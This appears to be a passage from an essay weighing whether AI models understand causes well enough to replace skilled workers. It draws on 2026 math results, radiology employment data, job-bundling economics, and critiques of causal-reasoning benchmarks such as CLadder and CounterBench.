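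This does not contradict the theorems, because the network took no actions and did not have to cope with changes. It does show that an excellent score on one task is weak evidence that a system has learned causes. The researchers also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that these were forces, and asked it to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor. All three models could no doubt have stated Newton's law on request, so they lacked the ability to notice that it applied, and clients pay professionals for that ability. Developers have since replaced these models.

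*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to design choices. The original network sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other, which it did badly. The researchers gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned Kepler's ellipses, and the researchers could read the ellipses' dimensions almost perfectly from its internal activity. When they also restricted it to the planet's last two positions, they could read the gravitational force instead.

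So a general-purpose network can learn the mechanism. But the version with the longer history, which had learned ellipses, predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipses. The researchers limited the other version's history to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. A system looking for an unknown law, or for the reason a firm is losing customers, would not have that hint.

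### The mathematical results of 2026

Results from the past year have weakened the claim that language models cannot reason. In May 2026, OpenAI's model resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem in geometry, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a better way to use the grid, but the number of pairs still grew only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a positive constant. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

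Erdős's arrangement comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for points on a plane. The model could not have reached this result by repeating what mathematicians had written, because most of it suggested that the conjecture was true. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, this is the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in a top mathematics journal if people had found it without AI.

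Progress has also been quick. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a problem he left open in 2016, about how fast the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement must win many copies of a game at once. He tried GPT 5.5 on it and got very little. A month later OpenAI had a proof, which starts where his own paper stopped and adds techniques that he thinks experts in neighbouring fields probably knew between them.

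OpenAI's internal model went on to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in rare cases by giving a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reports that the proof has been certified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. It also reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one, which OpenAI denies. The dispute affects how much credit the model should get for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

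These results refute the claim that language models cannot reason, but they are much weaker evidence about whether models can understand causes. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, so the Navier–Stokes proof is about the equations, and we need measurements to learn where the equations stop describing water. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a developer can have a computer do the same to produce a reward signal. A causal conclusion from the hospital's table can't be checked this way, because the right calculation depends on when the nurses recorded severity.

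But part of causal inference is deduction. Once we know that severity came first and is the only confounder, we can calculate the 70% recovery rate with algebra. In harder cases, working out whether the data can answer the question is a mathematical problem, and models that prove new theorems should be good at it. The models would still have to find out what the nurses did. OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant fields is also useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible for the deductive part, but its announcement includes no results from those fields.

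### From causal ability to replacement

Proponents can extend this argument to jobs by dividing a professional's expertise into knowledge of the field, reasoning from that knowledge to a particular case, and finding out the facts of the case by asking or testing. Models get the knowledge from text. The mathematical results suggest that they can do the reasoning, and agents already ask questions and run tests. Once one model can do all of this, its developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each copy costs far less than a salary, a firm with ten analysts may soon decide it needs only three.

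The weakest step is the claim that skill at finding causes will carry over from software and mathematics to medicine, business and law within a few years. Rerunning the tests on a repaired program takes seconds and often shows whether the repair worked. But a hospital testing a drug with a ten-point benefit would need to assign it at random among about 700 patients, and wait to see who recovers, to have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit at the usual 5% significance level. Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorem, which implies that an agent able to handle a wide range of tasks is at least as hard to train as an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent has to learn on the job, only as fast as the results of its actions arrive. This is a stronger reason to doubt that the skill will carry over soon than to doubt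 that it ever will.

Proponents reply, with good reason, that people face the same delays. Doctors don't run a 700-patient trial before writing a prescription. They rely on published trials, which the model has also read, and on the patients they have seen. A model used at a thousand hospitals could receive records from more patients in a few months than a doctor sees in a career. However, more records of the same kind would not remove the confounding. The model would need either some deliberate variation in treatment or the ability to investigate how doctors chose treatments.

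Much therefore depends on whether models can recognise what knowledge applies to an unfamiliar case. The three models in the orbit test mostly failed to do this. If models learn to do it reliably, premises 1 and 3 will both be false. Employers would then have machines that understand causes well enough for skilled work, but they would still have to decide whether to replace their workers.

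## Views on which causal understanding does not decide the matter

Some people think that machines could replace skilled workers without understanding causes, because imitation is enough for much professional work. Others think that firms will still need people even if machines come to understand causes, for reasons such as legal responsibility. Still others think that the ability machines lack is learning a job while doing it.

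### Imitating people who understand causes

Much skilled work consists of applying answers that somebody has already found. At the hospital, a statistician has to establish only once that severity is a confounder. The hospital can then write the calculation into a procedure, and a clerk who knows nothing about causation can follow it every month and correctly report that the drug helps. Tax guidance, standard contracts and treatment protocols also contain causal knowledge that their users rarely need to work out again. If this view is right, premise 2 is false for a large part of skilled work, and a model that has seen enough examples could do that part without understanding it.

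Developers already train models for such work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he quotes a bold version of the claim from Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who said that automating white-collar tasks is so valuable, and collecting data on them so easy, that we should expect it within five years even if AI progress stalls completely.

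Imitation should fail when conditions change. If the hospital switched to assigning the drug by lottery and recording severity a week after treatment, the same figures would mean that the drug does harm, but the clerk's procedure would still recommend it. Software that reads medical scans has had milder versions of this problem. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use slightly different equipment. One radiologist's software labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they make in the image.

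A developer can limit the harm from a system's lack of causal understanding by restricting it to familiar cases. IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few medical products that American regulators allow to work without a doctor reading the image. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must reject blurred photographs and refer those patients to a specialist. If one case in twenty is unusual and the software can identify it, a specialist who sees only the unusual cases can cover twenty times as many patients, but if the software can't, somebody has to check every case.

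In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws the same distinction for AI agents. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A firm can let the first agent work unsupervised on the tasks it handles, but not the second. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

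Having a person check the output does not fully solve the problem either. In a 2004 trial that Works in Progress describes, breast-screening specialists who used computer prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a group without the software found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because many doctors took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer. Today's software is much better, but doctors may trust it even more.

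Separating routine cases from the others may itself take an expert. Silicon Continent describes a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own specialised model for two years and still needed human agents to notice what customers did not say outright. A senior manager said that splitting off the routine tasks would mean constantly switching between the AI and a person, which would cost too much. Imitation therefore threatens jobs most where work is stable and somebody can spot exceptions cheaply. Such a firm would still need a few people who understand causes, to rewrite procedures when the law or the market changes.

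### Why a job can survive the automation of its tasks

Switching costs of this kind are central to *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by Garicano, Li and Wu. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites the book on the difference between a task and a job. Unpredictable demand, as at the Chinese firm, is one reason a task can be expensive to separate from the rest of a job, because nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need.

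Tasks also belong together when doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code instantly, but debugging it takes her twice as long because she didn't write it, she spends all her time debugging and finishes no more programs than before.

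Silicon Continent's remaining reasons concern responsibility and authority. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, it is hard to tell which of them was at fault, and banks and regulators want someone to answer for it. Silicon Continent also gives the example of a building contract that sets a delivery date but doesn't specify who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone must have the right to decide, and the loser accepts the decision more readily if the decider can be sued or fired for a bad one. A model might predict exactly what each choice would cost and still lack this authority, so better causal understanding would not give it this part of a manager's job.

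Some workers are still at risk under this theory. Customers could easily separate booking a flight from the rest of a travel agent's service, and employment among travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. Those who stayed moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy also reports Garicano's warning that an unpredictable, social job is safe only if it is also intellectually demanding. A kiosk may still replace a receptionist, for example, even though every visitor asks for something different.

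### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even useful AI will change work slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity did, with firms reorganising around it step by step. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, and Narayanan compares AI to the industrial revolution.

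In the keynote, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for and maintain. AI has sped up the writing and debugging, which he puts at perhaps one-third of the work. If that third took no time, an engineer could produce at most 1.5 times as much as before. He expects people to spend more of their time directing and evaluating machines, like a crane operator who controls the lifting without doing it. He also expects cheaper services to create work. For instance, AI makes lawsuits easier to file, and each one needs lawyers.

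He lists barriers to faster change besides unreliability. Firms have to connect models to their existing systems, professionals have to pass on unwritten knowledge, and legislators have to change rules that forbid some uses. A new model doesn't remove these barriers by itself, but it may help people remove them. For example, an agent can write the software that connects two databases or interview staff about how they work. Chicago Booth Review also reports that people have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That weakens the comparison with electricity, though an accountant's questions to a chatbot don't yet change how many accountants her firm needs.

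### If 80% of a job becomes instant

Suppose that a consultant needs five days for each case, and AI learns to do four days' worth of the work instantly. She still has to do the remaining day herself, so she can finish five cases a week instead of one. However fast the machine becomes, she can't exceed that:

maximum gain = 1 ÷ the share of working time that stays human = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

A firm with 100 consultants could now do the same work with 20, so it would have to sell five times as many cases to keep all 100 busy. Whether it can depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the consultants' time is the firm's only cost, their wages stay the same, and competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to clients, the price falls to one-fifth. With a constant elasticity of e, sales then grow by a factor of 5ᵉ and employment changes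 by a factor of 5ᵉ ÷ 5. The last column repeats the calculation for an AI that also takes over three-quarters of the remaining day, which leaves 5% of the job to people and raises the maximum gain to twentyfold.

| Elasticity of demand | Growth in sales when 20% stays human | Consultants employed when 20% stays human | Consultants employed when 5% stays human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clients buy no more) | none | 20 | 5 |
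| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45 | 22 |
| 1 | 5 times | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224 | 447 |

Cheaper work can thus create or destroy jobs, depending on how much demand grows as the price falls. If demand grows little, a bottleneck that would otherwise protect employment protects hardly anyone. The outcome in the bottom row is also the least likely to last. Clients may want five times as much legal advice at a fifth of the price, but few companies want twenty audits a year at any price. As AI takes over more of the remaining work, demand has to grow by ever larger multiples to keep everyone employed, and once AI does all of the work, no increase in demand will preserve jobs.

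This is the most serious objection to the view that jobs outlast their tasks, and Garicano accepts much of it. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) reports that he considers unbundling the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes cheap, AI takes over more of the tasks and leaves only "shells of jobs", which pay less because more people can do them. Coy notes that coordinating with an AI collaborator costs almost nothing. The Chinese firm's problem may shrink in the same way, because an AI that can also handle the delicate calls no longer needs to hand them over.

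### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he expects radiologists to work with AI.

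Radiology software has improved a great deal. Works in Progress describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 imaging products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, Chicago Booth Review reports. These products spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help to draft reports. But most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. The models can also add work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real.

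Hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open positions in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than a decade ago. Training programmes offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). Hospitals are buying AI to add capacity rather than to replace radiologists, according to a market report covered in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

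This is partly because interpreting images is only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time on it. If that part became instant, a radiologist could handle at most 1.56 times as many cases (1 ÷ 0.64). The average is old, and it includes radiologists who also teach or perform procedures, so the limit is higher for someone who reads scans all day. Demand has also grown, with radiologists' case loads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Both productivity and demand rose when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General, productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. American doctors, who could now get results sooner, ordered more scans, and imaging per insured patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

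But the shortage also has causes unrelated to AI. The population is ageing, and the number of radiologists grows only when more qualify than leave. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that training places increased by 33% between 2010 and 2025, while the number of practising radiologists grew by only 12%, about as much as the population. We don't know how many radiologists hospitals would want today without AI. The record shows that the prediction that the profession would soon be obsolete was wrong, but it doesn't show that AI created any of the vacancies.

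Law and insurance also give radiologists more protection than most workers have. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and standard malpractice policies now often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. A marketing analyst, for example, has no such protection. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that someone whose customers can't legally hire a replacement has reasonable job security, but that we can't extrapolate from this to other occupations.

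Narayanan once doubted that bundling fully explains the radiology case. In a 2025 comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he said he knew of no task at which human radiologists beat AI. AI's drop in performance at unfamiliar hospitals suggests that humans are better at one task, reading whatever scans come in, from any machine. A future model that handles unfamiliar scans well would remove that advantage, leaving radiologists more dependent on the rules and on their other duties.

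Those rules can change, and sometimes a company can do without a responsible human even if they don't. The maker of IDx-DR carries liability insurance and compensates clinics for harm from the software's mistakes if they followed the label. The software needs no legal standing because its maker bears the loss. This works for a narrow test with strict conditions of use, but a developer would take a much larger risk by guaranteeing every piece of advice a model gives in an open-ended legal dispute. I expect legal responsibility to keep many doctors and auditors in their jobs through 2031, though not necessarily the assistants who prepare their work.

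### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the important gap is models' inability to retain what they learn between sessions, rather than their lack of causal understanding. He spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy podcast transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. A human editor who starts at that level gets better as she notices what works and what her employer likes. A model's suggestions also improve within a session after Patel rewrites a few paragraphs, but the model loses what it has learned when the session ends.

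Models can leave notes for later sessions, but Patel thinks notes are a poor substitute for practice. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. However good the instructions, no beginner would play well at the first attempt. He also found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. In 2025 he estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more training data of the kind Bricken had in mind.

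He has kept to the diagnosis as models have improved. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Unlike someone checking a proof, an editor has to learn over months what a particular audience enjoys.

Learning on the job is partly separate from causal understanding. A doctor who forgot every patient overnight might still understand disease well, but she would be a poor employee. A saxophonist learns to produce a clear note by trying and listening, without knowing why the technique works. Much of what employees learn is also facts and habits that require no causal understanding, such as which client prefers phone calls.

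The two abilities overlap when someone learns from a failure. Patel says that people are useful partly because they can "interrogate their own failures". An editor who asks whether a clip flopped because of its title, its length or the day it went out is asking a causal question, and she may change one of these next time to find out. Unless she can separate such causes, longer experience may only teach her superstitions. The reason lost from Claude Code's summary is also causal knowledge, about what would go wrong without the change. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed, his former student, give a general reason to expect the overlap. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. On that account, a model could be released with a good general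 understanding of business and still need to learn what drives sales at a particular shop.

If Patel is right, premise 1 could be false and skilled workers could still be safe for a while. His critics reply that the gap may be easier to close than it looks. A firm could regularly retrain a model on the edits that its staff accepted and rejected, and the model might eventually run that process itself. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems. It also reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. According to Patel, no such solution had arrived by late November. But he now expects automated AI research to supply the missing ability, as he argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

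An employer may also not need every worker to learn. One experienced editor who remembers what the audience likes could direct several models that cannot remember this, and do without the juniors she used to train. If models do become able to learn on the job, they will have an advantage over people, because copies at different firms could pool what they have learned. Confidentiality would limit such sharing between competing clients, but a large employer could share one copy's experience with all the others it runs.

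## Do models reason about causes or repeat patterns? Tests with written questions

In 2023 Kıcıman, Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of real quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 chose the right direction for 97% of the pairs. But textbooks contain most of the answers, so a model could pass this test by repeating what it has read, without reasoning about causes.

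Zhijing Jin and colleagues then built two benchmarks on which general knowledge should help much less. CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions about made-up numbers. Corr2Cause gives a list of correlations among variables called A, B, C and so on, and the model has to decide whether a causal claim follows. Early scores were low. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 got 70.4% of CLadder's questions right and 62% of the counterfactual ones. Guessing would score 50%. On Corr2Cause, the first models did hardly better than guessing. Scores have since risen so far that researchers now disagree about what a high score means.

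### How CLadder makes its questions

A computer program writes CLadder's questions. It picks a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and a story that gives the variables names. It then assigns probabilities and chooses one of ten question types, which span the three levels of Pearl's ladder. Templates turn all this into English. Because the program has the complete structural causal model, it can compute the right answer with a formula. Some versions use nonsense names, as in "zory affects gwet".

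Vamosi had two reasoning models debate a question about students at an elite institution. Talent and hard work both affect who gets in, and among the students admitted, the two have a correlation of −0.66. The models were asked whether talent affects how hard a student works. The correct answer is no. Admission is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. A student who got in without much talent had usually worked hard, so talent and hard work are negatively correlated among those admitted even if they are unrelated among all applicants. DeepSeek-R1 first answered yes because the correlation was large, and changed its answer after Qwen3 explained the mistake.

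Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, read the program's code and found that it never uses the correlation to compute the answer. If the question is whether talent affects effort, the answer is always no, and if the question is whether talent does *not* affect effort, the answer is always yes. A system that knows only correlations can therefore get every question of this type right by looking for the word "not".

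Questions about the effect of a treatment have a different shortcut. Suppose a question asks whether a drug makes recovery more likely, and the first two recovery rates it lists are 80% for untreated mild cases and 90% for treated ones. The proper method averages over mild and severe cases, while the shortcut compares only the first two numbers. Both give the right answer if the drug also helps severe cases. But if it cut recovery among severe cases from 40% to 20%, and mild and severe cases were equally common, treating everyone would lower overall recovery from 60% to 55%, and the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Such questions must be rare in CLadder, because Clarke and colleagues found that the first two probabilities separated the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly, even in questions that listed seven probabilities.

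They then trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". The random forest cannot represent a causal graph. It scored 87% on 9,866 newly generated questions, while recent reasoning models score a little over 90%.

The companies' models may have learned these patterns too. CLadder has been public since 2023, other researchers have copied it into many places, and nobody outside the companies can check what their models trained on. Clarke and colleagues showed that a little exposure is enough. They tested four small open models that had probably never seen CLadder, which scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 questions with answers, and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters,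 improved about as fast as one with 32 billion. We would expect the larger model to improve faster if the training had taught them to reason.

### What the deletions prove

Clarke and colleagues next removed the background and the description of the causal graph from the questions. Nobody can be sure which calculation is right without them, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers then removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that. They conclude that the models probably exploit superficial patterns learned from CLadder's data.

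The deletions show that a model can do well on CLadder without the graph, but it may still use the graph when it has one. To find out whether it does, we need questions on which the shortcut and the proper method give different answers, such as the version of the hospital example in which the drug harms severe cases.

General knowledge may also explain part of the result. The questions in these experiments had everyday subjects, so a model that reads about talent, effort and admission can fill in the missing arrows, as a person would. It can also guess that a medicine helps when the figures are missing. Repeating the deletions on questions with nonsense names would show how much of the accuracy comes from general knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored between 94% and 95% on all of CLadder's original question sets, including those with nonsense names and implausible causes, but nothing had been deleted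 from those questions.

The paper's scores by question type are another reason to doubt that the models rely on the same patterns as the random forest.

| Accuracy on CLadder | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
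| Collider bias (talent and effort) | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gets almost a third of the collider questions wrong, even though their pattern is the easiest to learn. The questions in the last row state rules that determine what would have happened. The forest does no better than chance on these, while both reasoning models score above 93%. The reasoning models might have found a subtler pattern, since the small models that scored above 94% overall after training almost certainly got many of these questions right too. But GPT-5.5 scores 24 points higher on them when it reasons before answering, which is easier to explain if it is working through the rules than if it is recognising a template.

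Another experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on these models. Clarke and colleagues removed one token at a time from individual questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong when they cut "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time even with no tokens removed. These questions only required it to combine probabilities, at the lowest level of the ladder. The paper calls the model simply GPT-5.2, its name for the version without extended reasoning. That version got 75% of such questions right, compared with 99% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. The fragility may therefore be mostly a problem of answering too fast, but an employer can't always tell how much reasoning a product does before it answers.

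### Two results for the same model on CounterBench

Models that had learned to reason about causes should also do well on a similar benchmark from other researchers. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote counterfactual questions for one such benchmark, *CounterBench*, and found that most of the models they tried did about as well as random guessing. Clarke and colleagues got the same result when they ran newer models on 1,200 of these questions, which use abstract names. GPT-3.5 scored 48.6%, GPT-4o 52.2%, GPT-5.2 50.8%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol between 49% and 52%, with or without reasoning. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%.

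However, *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-5.5 on CounterBench and reported a score of 83.6%. Five other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored between 77% and 86%. Neither paper explains why their results differ.

The lack of improvement across models in Clarke and colleagues' results is suspicious. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ enormously on almost every other test, yet neither does better than chance on this one. The forest's success also shows that simple patterns predict most of the answers, so a model that scores 50% is neither reasoning nor picking up those patterns. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, and the prompt or the scoring could have hidden what the models can do. The two teams may also have used different questions. Until somebody reruns both versions, CounterBench is poor evidence for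 either side.

### Corr2Cause and the swapped graphs

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. Suppose that A, B and C are the only variables, that A and B each correlate with C, and that A and B are independent of each other. If no influences cancel out exactly, only one causal graph fits, in which A and B both cause C. Suppose instead that all three correlate, but A and B become independent once we know C. Three graphs fit: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. "A causes C" holds in only one of the three, so it doesn't follow, and the correct answer is no. The benchmark's questions have up to six variables, which allows many more graphs.

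*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. The correct answer is yes for only 180 of the 1,162 questions, so a model that always said no would be right about 85% of the time. The researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of true claims that the model accepts with the share of its yes answers that are right. Always answering no scores zero, and a perfect score is 100. Qwen scored 77.5 when the prompt explained a standard procedure for working out the causal graph, and 86.5 when it also had to write the graph down in a fixed format before answering. The score fell by only two to four points on versions of the questions with renamed variables or reworded claims.

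The larger graphs are more informative because they go beyond the published benchmark. On random graphs with seven variables, Qwen scored 28 when it answered directly and 92 when it wrote the graph down first. On a harder set with eight variables, writing the graph down raised its score from 9 to 60. Memorising the public questions would not explain the high score on the seven-variable graphs, and writing the graph down would not have helped a model that could not reason about causal structure. These were small pilot tests, but the differences are very large.

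Sun and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment needed to follow up the CLadder deletions. In 192 cases, they gave Qwen a correct graph and a claim, without the original list of correlations. They then replaced the graph with another valid one that made a true claim false or a false claim true. Qwen's answer changed to match in 173 cases, or 90%. When they instead listed the same graph's arrows in a different order, the answer changed in two cases, so the model clearly used the graph in this experiment.

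But Qwen's score fell to 36 when the researchers removed the explanation of the procedure and asked only for a causal analysis. It could follow the procedure but seldom came up with it. Similarly, the models in the orbit test could surely have stated Newton's law but did not apply it. A bigger model might recall the procedure unprompted. Otherwise, the client has to employ someone who knows which procedure to ask for.

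### Counterfactuals and the step that tests leave out

Counterfactual questions should be harder than questions about interventions because they need an extra step. The severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have had an 80% chance of recovering without it. To find that number, we first had to use her recovery to learn about her luck, then change the treatment and work out the result. Skipping the first step gives 40%, the general recovery rate for untreated severe cases.

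*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that many tests of counterfactual reasoning can be passed without that first step, so their scores are too high. It tests models on programs and mathematics problems that require all three steps. For models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was 25% to 40% lower on questions about counterfactuals than on questions about interventions.

Scores also decline when the questions are about ordinary prose. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages, one for each level of the ladder. All three questions use the same passage, so harder texts can't explain the lower scores. GPT-5 got 93% right on finding a cause in the passage, 82% on predicting the effect of a new action, and 72% on counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. Each question had five options, so guessing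 would score 20%.

Some of that decline may come from the questions. For questions about the cause, the answer was in the passage, and the researchers took it from existing annotations. For the other two levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct answer and people edited it. What would have happened in a story is often open to dispute, so a model may lose points for a reasonable answer that differs from Gemini's. CLadder's counterfactuals follow fixed rules, so their answers aren't open to dispute, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 94% on them.

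Even "it depends" can be hard to mark as right or wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test with 100 counterfactual claims that a model can call valid, invalid or conditional on further facts. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" for 92% of them. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, whereas the much older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. The paper calls this paralysis under uncertainty. That criticism is fair if the claims were clearly invalid, and a consultant who answered every question this way would lose clients. But "it depends" is the correct answer in many real cases. The hospital's records and trials, for example, fit both a rule under which the patient would probably have recovered without the drug and one under which the drug saved her.

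*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested whether models do worse on policy findings that are counter-intuitive, as one might expect if they repeat common opinion. On questions with three possible answers, the models were right 69% of the time when the finding was counter-intuitive and 68% when it was obvious. Results on the counter-intuitive questions varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 was right only 43% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.2 did far better. The training text may include the studies behind the findings, so GPT-5.2 may have done better because it was trained on more of them rather than because it reasons better.

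### Open questions graded by another model

Professionals seldom answer just yes or no. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench to test longer explanations, using 220 questions adapted from websites such as xkcd's What If, Quora and a forum on alternate history. A question might be what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. No single answer is right, so the researchers grade the explanation. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

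The grader is itself a language model, GPT-5.4, and gives each answer two equally weighted scores. For the process score, it breaks the answer into separate claims, lists the causal links between them, and checks whether the answer's text explicitly supports each link. The score is the share of links that are supported. For the other score, it rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer covers the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty.

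The process score therefore measures how clearly an answer spells out its causal links. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not judge whether those links are true in the real world. An essay could get full marks for process by arguing step by step that smartphones caused the 2008 financial crisis. A correct essay could lose marks because the grader must reject any link supported only by common knowledge. The second score partly covers whether the links are true, since its criteria include the constraints of the subject.

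The process score also seems to depend on how the answer is written. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to reason explicitly about causes, its process score rose from 57 to 68 on questions about history and society but fell from 73 to 64 on science and technology. The same instruction is unlikely to have made the model's reasoning much better in one area and much worse in the other. Errors in the grader's list of links may also lower all the scores. People who checked a sample found that 89% to 92% of the links were valid.

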